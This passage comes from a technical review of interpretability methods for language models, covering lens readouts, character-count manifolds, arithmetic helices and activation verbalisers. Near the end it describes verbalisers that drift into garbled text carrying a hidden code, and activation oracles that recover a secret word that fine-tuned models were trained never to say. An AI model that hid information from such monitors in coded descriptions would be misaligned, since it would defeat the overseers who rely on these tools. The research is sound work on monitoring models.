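and the concept survives. If the two are inseparable, averaging should blur them. In fact, the averaged activations made the correct Chinese word more probable than activations from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain. The results were similar in six other models. From the averaged activations, the models could also write definitions about as good as those they wrote for the word itself, as judged by similarity to dictionary definitions.

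This is strong evidence that the languages share a representation, but it doesn't show whether that representation is English. If the model converted the German, Dutch and Russian words for a book into the English word "book", averaging would preserve the English word too. The tests also used simple words for things people can picture. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

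The best evidence that models think in English comes from a J-lens swap. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of "小" (small). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the correct answer, "大" (big), along with the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese". When they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", Claude answered "长" (long). They take this to mean that the model in some sense thinks in English and separately represents the language it should answer in.

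The swap shows that the model uses something in those directions, but not that it is specifically English. A direction that mostly represents BIG and lies close to the English word would produce the same result. He et al. found that a lens fitted on Chinese text often gives Chinese words for the same activation, which makes this explanation more likely. If repeating the swap with directions from a Chinese-fitted lens worked equally well, calling the representation English would be arbitrary.

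An English word would also sometimes be a poor substitute for the concept. French "printemps" (the season) and "ressort" (a metal coil) both translate as "spring". A model that kept only the English word couldn't choose between the German translations "Frühling" and "Feder", so it would need to represent the meaning another way. On balance, "concepts that lie near English words" fits the evidence better than "English", at least for models trained mostly on English text. Claim C then holds only loosely, since the directions are close to words but not identical to them.

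### A category that appears as eighty names

A concept that has a single-token name can still appear in a readout as many other words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word from the list as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any of the middle layers.

When the words in the list were unrelated, the readout at any comma included only about six of the words already read, however long the list became. At a single layer, it included only one or two. When all the words belonged to one category, the readout included almost all 80 after the first few, even those the model had not yet reached. In a list of animals, the readout after the first word, "shark", already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it was mostly animal words, whether or not they had appeared in the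 list.

The readout included words the model had not read, so it can't have remembered them. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the directions of its members. When the list changed from animals to colours, one colour was enough to fill most of the readout with colour words. Within a category, though, individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them.

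Overlapping directions can explain how one concept produces so many words. Suppose each animal's direction is 0.6 times a shared "animal" part plus 0.8 times a part of its own, where all the parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An activation that contains one unit of the shared part and nothing about any particular animal scores 0.6 on all 80 names. A lens would then list dozens of animals even though the model represents one category.

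Seeing "whale" in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model represents whales in particular. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the number of active token directions, about 25 in Claude's middle layers, is not a count of the concepts the model is holding. Another of their measurements suggests that token directions only approximate the directions the model uses. In the first of the middle layers, the feed-forward parts amplified the sparse autoencoder features that aligned best with the J-space even more than they amplified J-lens directions. The training of those features did not tie them to single tokens.

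### Concepts with no word yet

If no token fits a concept, researchers can create one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They added a row to the embedding matrix for a new token, which the model could read but not write, and froze every other weight. Each training prompt was a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap. Each prompt came with two responses, one that showed the concept and an ordinary one that didn't. Training adjusted the new row to make the first response more likely.

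Most of the concepts tested, such as short answers or flattery, already have ordinary names. One exception was answers to which Google's Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma's answers had this property 67% of the time when the prompt contained a new token for it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A single input vector can therefore convey a property that has no everyday word.

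Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. For a token trained to produce wrong answers, the model described responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such descriptions, they put the description into the prompt in place of the new token and measured how much of the trained behaviour it reproduced:

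share of the gap closed = (score with the description − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

The researchers tested both single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. A stronger model wrote the longer descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about the token. Training started from the embedding of an existing word, shown in the second column below.

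| Concept | Starting word | New token | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 36% ("exact") |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 2% ("solitary") |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 17% ("unmatched") |
| Refusals | single | 95% | 76% | 23% ("ineffective") |
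| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 13% ("small") |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained vectors, while single words did much worse. For these concepts, the results fit claim D, that words can express everything that matters inside the model, better than a version of C that allows only one word per concept. However, the summarising model read answers that Gemma wrote while the new token was influencing its behaviour, so some descriptions may reflect how Gemma wrote as well as what it said about the token.

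Some of the synonyms probably come from the starting word. For the token that produced frequent use of "like", the model gave the starting word itself, "single", along with "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", and these had almost no effect. For the token that produced short answers, it gave "exact" and "precise", which are close to the starting word "accurate", though these did shorten the answers. Training apparently moved the vector far enough to change the model's behaviour but left it close enough to the original word to affect the synonyms.

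Other synonyms worked although no person would have chosen them. In an early trial with a token for one-sentence answers, one synonym Gemma suggested was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the training examples. It also reduced the median response of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a problem for anyone who reads a model's words by their dictionary meanings, because a word can have a repeatable effect on the model that its ordinary meaning wouldn't suggest.

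## Computation that leaves no word in the readout

Claim D is that words can express everything that matters inside a model. A weak version is hard to refute, because a long enough sentence can describe almost any quantity. A stronger version is that whatever a model uses will appear as a word in a lens readout. This version can be tested, and it fails on some ordinary tasks. The clearest example is the number of characters in a line of text, which is missing from the readout even though it has a short name.

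### Breaking lines at the right width

Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break wherever the next word wouldn't fit. The model isn't given the length of each token, so it has to count characters somehow.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looked for this count in the J-lens readout. The researchers gave Claude eleven short passages, each with three different tasks. They then repeated the tasks while swapping the directions for the numbers 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69. One passage gave these results:

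| Task | Numbers in the readout | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | A line break at about the right width | No change |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line's length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern, and Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The answer to the first-letter task contains no number, so the numbers in the readout can't be there just because Claude is about to write one. They seem to appear when Claude needs the count for something other than breaking lines.

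*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason to expect some computation to leave no word in the readout. If only one part of the network produces a piece of information and only one other part uses it, the two parts don't need a standard direction and can share any format that works.

When a count does reach the readout, it can be imprecise. In another test, the researchers told Claude to silently count the characters in each line. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout showed "forty" in the middle layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". On Claude Opus 4.5, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the line's true width, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction.

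### A count stored along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) explains how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, breaks lines. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. To see how the model stores this count, the researchers averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve with neighbouring counts next to each other.

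Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers also found ten features that cover the curve in overlapping stretches. At one word, two were active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters into the line and the other for roughly 45 to 65, and no token stands for a range like these.

A probe that used a single direction predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). This could suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line, though that would be little use for the next step, which compares the count with the width of the line of text. Attention heads compare vectors by their dot product, and if the count and the width were single numbers, the dot product would just multiply them. A count of 45 would give 2,250 for a 50-character line of text and 4,500 for a 100-character one, although the second has far more room left.

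A circle makes the comparison possible. Suppose each character turns a clock hand by 6 degrees, one hand shows the count, and another shows the width. If an attention head turns the width's hand back by five characters, the dot product becomes

cos(6° × (width − 5 − count)).

For a width of 50, this is 0 at 30 characters, 0.5 at 35 and 1 at 45, so the head responds most strongly five characters before the limit. The circle repeats every 60 characters, so a width of 110 would give the same results. Extra dimensions can separate the two widths, which is one reason to use a twisting curve instead of a plain circle.

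Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and the matching width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) After one head's matrices transformed these directions, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. That head alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

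Near the output, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters out of about 50, and the next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten more. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of code changes, also disrupted the count. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 other character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

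If newer Claude models also use this mechanism, the J-lens experiment has two gaps. First, counting begins in the earliest layers, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Users of the lens often skip those layers. For example, *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. Second, once the model has compared the count with the line width, it needs only the number of characters left. Swapping the forties for the sixties wouldn't change that number, and the researchers looked only for two-digit numbers and number words, so they would have missed a single digit such as 8. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can break lines without a word-like total, but it doesn't rule out a word-like number at a later step.

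### Numbers as clock hands

Arithmetic offers another example of geometry that a list of words describes badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized open models add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a position on a line plus positions on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

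Each circle acts as a clock hand that completes a turn every T numbers. With a single circle, the line and the circle together form a helix, like a coiled spring, so the researchers call the full version a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model can add the angles of their hands. For 37 + 25:

| Period | Hand for 37 | Hand for 25 | Hand for the sum | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
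| 2 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | 0 | The sum is even |
| 5 | 2/5 turn | 0 | 2/5 turn | The remainder after dividing by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 7/10 turn | 5/10 turn | 2/10 turn | The last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 37/100 turn | 25/100 turn | 62/100 turn | The sum is 62 |

In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, a few attention heads move both numbers to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into token scores.

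To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a prompt, then replaced its activation with the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points. Restoring the whole original activation raised it by 8.3, and restoring only the nine dimensions with the most variation raised it by 6.1. The helix also has nine dimensions, so it captures what the model uses for addition better than those nine do. It did worse than they did on multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure beyond the helix.

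Unlike "35 to 55 characters", every number in these experiments has its own token, so a lens could in principle name it. But the readout might look odd. If we ignore the line and give the four circles equal weight, the cosine similarity between two numbers that differ by d is

(cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)) / 4.

The similarity between 37 and 47 is 0.95, while between 37 and 38 it is 0.28. If the number tokens had matching directions, a readout for 37 would list 27 and 47 well ahead of 36 and 38. The real pattern in GPT-J would be less extreme because its slower circles are larger, which brings neighbouring numbers closer together.

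Later work with the J-lens found patterns of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a feature in one feed-forward part that is active when a sum ends in 95. The researchers applied the J-lens to the direction the feature reads from. Number tokens scored highly if they ended in 5 or if their last two digits were close to 95, and only numbers ending in 95 met both conditions. The J-lens recovered what the feature does, but the researchers had to plot the scores of all the number tokens from 000 to 999 to see it. A list of the top ten would probably have looked like unrelated numbers.

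Many other models give each digit its own token, so 22 has no token of its own. The reviewer of the Anthropic paper thinks these models probably have a direction for 22 anyway.

### One swap, sixteen functions

Numbers also gave the worst results in a broader test of J-lens swaps. The researchers wrote prompts that apply different functions to the same word, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They made the same swap in all of them, such as "France" to "China". If every part of the network that uses the country reads it from the same direction, one swap should change all the answers.

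The experiment used four functions for each of four categories and twelve swaps for each function, for a total of 192 trials. Swapping countries made the expected answer the model's top choice in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps succeeded in 34 of 96 trials for months and animals combined, with months doing better, and in 0 of 48 for number words. After most failed swaps, the model's top choice was still the correct answer for the original word. Doubling the strength of the edit raised total successes from 76 to 101.

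The researchers offer two explanations for the zero. The model may do calculations with small numbers outside the J-space. Or it may have a general-purpose representation of each number that behaves like the word-like representations of countries but doesn't quite line up with the direction for the number's token, so the lens would not detect it.

On the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded, which shows that number-token directions can take part in a calculation. Swaps of 4 and 17 failed, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

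The 2 and the 7 fit the second explanation better. The researchers traced which parts of the activations influenced the answer and found that the 2 never appeared as a word because the model had merged it with the multiplication into "doubled". Swapping the 7 made the expected answer more likely, but didn't make it the most likely answer. The model may have merged the 7 with the addition in the same way, and no single token means "add seven". Overall, most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the activations that the token directions didn't capture.

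Another experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would build a vector for each number without using token directions, by averaging middle-layer activations over many prompts that apply one function to it, such as naming the next number. They would then replace one number's vector with another's in prompts for the other three functions. If the model has one general representation that the lens misses, the swaps should change the answers for all the functions, as well as the model's answer when asked which number it just read. If separate circuits handle each function, the swaps should change answers mainly for the function the vectors came from. The edits would need to be limited to the middle layers, because an edit in the first layers would amount to changing the word in the prompt.

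In GPT-J, a helix had some effect on all six tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried. But they fitted a new helix for each task, so they didn't test whether one representation serves them all.

### Writing Spanish without using "Spanish"

With line breaks, the relevant word is missing from the readout. In the Spanish test, the word was there, but the model didn't need it to write Spanish. The full experiment used eight passages in various languages and four kinds of task. For the Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

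| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give a word or fact linked to the language | "Hola"; the peseta | "Bonjour"; the franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes, at an inserted French sentence | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. The swap changed the answers on essentially every trial of the first two tasks but had little effect on the other two.

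The model's answer about the French sentence did not change. If the model had compared the inserted sentence with a stored word for the passage's language, changing that word to "French" should have hidden the difference. The model apparently compared something else, perhaps the forms of the words themselves.

The result is weaker because the paper describes the swap as covering the question's tokens, so the model may still have been able to read an unedited "Spanish" from the passage when it continued the text.

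### Past tense without "past"

Tests of grammar gave similar results without a swap. The researchers showed Claude a passage and asked it either to predict the next word or to name some property of the text. "Past" appeared in the readout as Claude read the passage if it had to say when the events took place. The word never appeared if Claude only had to continue the same passage, although the continuation required the past tense. "Adjective" appeared at three positions when Claude had to name the next word's part of speech, but at none when it had to supply the adjective itself. In both versions of each test, Claude's predictions matched the property, so it must have represented the property in some form.

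A second experiment measured the word for a property separately from the property itself. The properties were programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalisation, and the researchers used 24 texts for each. For example, they showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python, or showed it real Python code. For each property, they measured the J-lens score of its name and the output of a probe trained on real examples. They removed the probe's J-space component so that it could respond only to other parts of the activation.

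Telling Claude to imagine a property usually raised the score of the property's name by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, whereas real examples moved the probe by three to six. Claude can therefore have "python" in its readout while still representing the code as JavaScript. With a real past-tense sentence, the tense probe rose by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking, so Claude can also represent the past tense without that word in its readout.

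Ravichander and colleagues showed with tense probes that a probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information. The next-word predictions are better evidence that Claude uses the tense, though they don't show which part of the activation is responsible.

### Why the misses are systematic

The lens would miss some concepts however many prompts we read, because a ranking favours concepts that line up strongly with a few tokens over those that line up weakly with many. Reading more prompts would eventually reveal only the concepts missed because of random noise. A simple model shows how a ranking can keep missing the same concepts.

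Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each with a random direction vector of the same length. The cosine similarity between a given concept and a random token direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. A similarity of 0.1 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and only about 0.08% of random directions exceed it. With 100,000 tokens, nearly 80 will exceed it by chance, and the tenth highest similarity will be about 0.117.

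Now suppose the concept is "the user is stalling", which has a similarity of 0.1 with each of fifty relevant words, such as "delay", "later" and "excuse". About 80 unrelated tokens score higher by chance, so they fill the top ten, and the fifty words rank from about 80th to 130th. Repeating the measurement won't help, because the same unrelated tokens will come up whenever the activation consists mainly of this concept.

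Words can still express much of this concept, but a top-ten list of scores doesn't show this. If the fifty directions are perpendicular to each other, together they account for 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, or half, of the concept's squared length. Someone who knew which fifty words to look for could easily detect the concept by adding up their similarities, which total 5. The total for fifty random words would usually be within about 0.4 of zero.

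Other content in the activation makes the problem worse. If unrelated content accounts for half of the activation's squared length, these words' similarities fall to about 0.07 and their ranks to around 1,270th.

The example depends on its assumptions, especially the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a similarity of 0.1 would be 6.4 standard deviations from the average, and the fifty words would fill the top of the list. To stay hidden, the concept would have to be spread more thinly, with a similarity of perhaps 0.05 to each of 200 words. Real token directions also aren't random. The directions of related words overlap, and if they share a part that matches the concept, the words can all score highly, as the animal names did when Claude read a list of animals. The readout is most likely to miss concepts whose related words have little in common.

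The averaging in the J-lens introduces another bias. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are roughly directions along which a small change grows in a similar way across contexts as it passes through the later layers. Ostrow tested the theory on open language models and on a small transformer that predicted the output of a simple random process with a hidden state. Changing the process to make a feature more or less coherent changed the J-lens's response to it as predicted.

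Averaging over contexts can hide a direction's effect. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score in every context. This probably affects curved representations more than straight ones, because the direction that means "one more character" changes along the curve.

A different vocabulary can sometimes reveal a concept that would otherwise be missing from the readout. The reviewer's team saw this in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some equivalent to whole English phrases. On puns, crossword clues and the first lines of poems, the J-lens showed tokens such as "是什么意思", which means "what does it mean". Pushing the activations away from four such tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Given the prompt "A boiled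 egg every morning is hard to beat", the original model explained the joke, but after this edit it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast.

These results are preliminary because the team used only two hand-picked prompts for each type of wordplay, and simply removing the directions had little effect. But they suggest Qwen represents something like "work out what this means", which the J-lens could show only because the vocabulary happened to include a token for it. The team suspects that other models have similar representations without a matching token.

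### What the other features encode

The cases so far are individual examples, but a rough count suggests how common such content might be. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* took sparse autoencoder features from Claude, a million of them at one layer, and used the J-lens to score each feature's direction against the whole vocabulary. It counted a feature as aligned with the J-space if a few tokens scored far above the rest, leaving out features that mainly prepare the next token. Across layers, aligned features made up at most about 15% of all features.

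One aligned feature responds to numerical limits in phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". Its top tokens are forms of the word "limit" in several languages, although the model isn't about to write that word. Most of the least aligned features concern grammar, layout and other details of the text. One detects the variable in a loop that counts down, another detects the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third detects the section headings of academic papers. Their top tokens have no apparent connection with what they detect.

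The 15% is a share of features, not of the model's computation. Aligned features tend to activate more strongly than others, but in the later middle layers they activate less often. The percentage also depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations, since one feature can mix word-like content with other content.

Like a top-ten list, the measure is also biased toward features that relate strongly to a few words. A feature related weakly to fifty words has no sharp peak, so it would count as outside the J-space even if words could express half of it. A feature with a low score can still have a clear description, but one like "the first digit of a page range in an academic citation" takes a phrase rather than a token.

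## Describing an activation in sentences

A lens only ranks single tokens, so its readout can't contain a phrase as long as "the first digit of a page range in an academic citation". An activation verbaliser avoids this limit because it is a language model that writes about an activation in free text. It can describe things that have no token, such as a range of character counts or the idea that a user is stalling. But language models can also write fluently about things they haven't read, so each verbalisation method needs evidence that its descriptions come from the activation.

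### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The simplest methods need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on one prompt, copies an activation, and pastes it over a placeholder token in a second run. The second prompt might be "Tell me facts about X", with the activation in place of X, and the model continues the text. Kaplan and colleagues used the same technique when they asked Llama to repeat a word it had received only as an activation.

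The logit lens is a special case of this method, in which the activation is pasted directly into the last layer. Pasting it into an earlier layer lets the model describe it in words. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", descriptions of activations from successive layers referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander himself. On twelve tasks that required extracting a fact or attribute from an activation, the method beat trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five.

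However, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after the paste can add information. If an activation identifies France, those layers can supply "Paris" from the model's general knowledge, even if the activation contained no information about Paris. The answer can't come from the original prompt, though, because the model has no access to it after the paste.

A similar method from the same year also tries to separate what comes from the activation from what the model adds. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, asked Llama-2-70B-Chat to summarise a message that consisted of five copies of an activation. They then scored each word of the summary:

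relevance = probability of the word with the activation inserted − its probability without the activation, given the same preceding words

Suppose the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". "Everest" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a relevance of 0.89. "Attraction" might have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, for a relevance of 0.05, because the word is likely to follow "popular tourist" whatever the activation contains.

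Chen and colleagues tested the method on texts from simulated game worlds, where the model had to identify which of two states an object was in. The model was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. It did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples.

A high relevance shows that the activation affected a word, but the word can still be wrong. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an activation conflicts with a familiar association. They gave a model a sentence about a purple broccoli, copied the activation at "broccoli", and pasted it into a question asking whether X was green or purple. They repeated this with many other objects, some with a strong default colour for the model and some without. Across four models, the faithful answer, meaning the colour from the sentence, was less common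 for objects with a default colour, by 11.84% to 28.47% (18.84% on average). For those objects, the models answered faithfully only 23% to 48% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

Their correction subtracts the model's ordinary preference:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the activation − α × score with the plain word

For example, suppose "green" scores 5 and "purple" scores 4 with the activation, while with the plain word "broccoli" green scores 6 and purple 2. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 for green and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 for purple, so the answer changes from green to purple. The most reliable version of the correction raised the share of faithful colour answers to between 49% and 73%. But every correct answer in the test was the less familiar one, so the results don't show how often the correction would wrongly reject a familiar answer.

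This bias is a particular problem for anyone looking for unusual thoughts, because a describing model is most likely to replace those with something ordinary. Even a faithful description supports only limited conclusions. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the description "Paris" as evidence that the activation encodes Paris, but not that the model endorses Paris as its answer.

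### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Models describe middle-layer activations badly, and one reason may be that they never receive these activations as input during ordinary training. LatentQA, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2024, trains a verbaliser for the task. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and an answer. For instance, a prompt might tell an assistant to talk like a pirate. The researchers record the assistant's activations during a conversation, and the verbaliser learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes the prompts and the question-answer pairs.

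The researchers know the right answers because they know what the prompt contained. The verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether existing benchmarks could detect this. They used six sets of questions from earlier work, on topics such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and added a baseline that received the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average scores:

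| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, no activations | 64% | 68% |
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 64%. This shows that reconstructing the text would be enough to get the trained verbaliser's score, though it doesn't prove that the verbaliser does this.

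### Facts that are not in the text

Li and colleagues then designed a test that text inversion couldn't solve. They trained a target model on biographies of made-up people, so it learned each person's country, favourite food and four other facts. The verbaliser didn't learn these facts. The researchers gave the target model prompts that named a person without stating the facts, and asked the verbaliser about the resulting activations.

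When the facts fitted common associations with the names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented people and invented answers, the LatentQA verbaliser and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six questions. The 72% therefore seems to come mostly from what a language model would guess from a name.

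In the reverse test, the verbaliser had learned about the invented people but the target model had not. The verbaliser still gave the answers invented for them 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question and method. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because the verbaliser's training data had at most ten possible answers per question and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. But the verbaliser could only have got the invented answers from its own memory.

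The zero scores are harder to interpret because the facts may not have been in the activations. In a version with more people and fewer possible answers, a probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a similar point in *Activation Oracles*, in reply to an earlier version of Li's paper. Their activation oracles are verbalisers with broader training, on about a million examples. They added two tasks to the LatentQA data: answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives. The second task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

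Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test, on which open models improved from about 5% without training to about 14% after training on all three tasks. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The researchers note that the target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. A model that can recall a fact only when asked in a certain way may not have that fact in its activations when it reads the person's name.

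Their best evidence comes from a different test, on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had never seen activations from these versions, and the secret word wasn't in the prompts. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Neither text inversion nor the oracle's own memory explains this result well, so the oracle must have read at least some of these words from the activations.

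It was still wrong in nearly four cases out of five, and the oracles give confident answers whether or not there is good evidence for them. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a follow-up from June 2026, reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes training them on better conversations and giving them activations from several layers at once.

The wording of the question also matters. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by around 10%. The oracle can also guess from the question itself. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" may be a plausible answer whatever the activation contains.

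### Rebuilding the activation from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. It uses two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and the rebuilder outputs a vector from that text alone. The method scores the description by how closely this vector matches the original activation.

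Copies of the target can't do this well at first, so the researchers begin with ordinary supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write the summary from the activation at that point, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activation from the summary. The main training then repeats these steps:

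1. Run the target model on a text and take an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of h.
3. Have the rebuilder turn each description into a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions with small errors, and adjust the rebuilder to reduce its error on the descriptions it has just read.

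A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, and the rebuilt activations have an average squared error of 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A rebuilder that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

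The supervised stage typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, but the comparison is loose, because the J-lens figure comes from adding up a few fixed vectors, while the autoencoder uses hundreds of tokens and most of a language model. Still, free text can clearly convey much more of an activation than a short list of words.

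### What a good reconstruction proves

A high score proves that the description carries information the rebuilder can use, but not that the target model represented that information in words. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the length of a line as a position on a curve. A description such as "about 42 characters into the line" could let a rebuilder that has learned the curve find the right point on it, even though the target never used those words. A good reconstruction is therefore better evidence for claim D, that words can express what matters inside the model, than for claim C, that the model reasons in word-like directions.

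The text might carry the information in a hidden code rather than in its ordinary meaning. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while their scores kept rising. To check the finished autoencoders for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

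A description with a good score can still contain false sentences. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that wasn't in the passage. The claim was false, but it still indicated to the rebuilder that the text was about Korean dynastic history. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify the false claims in any one description.

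Confabulations like this are common, and further training didn't reduce them. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so they don't know whether these patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

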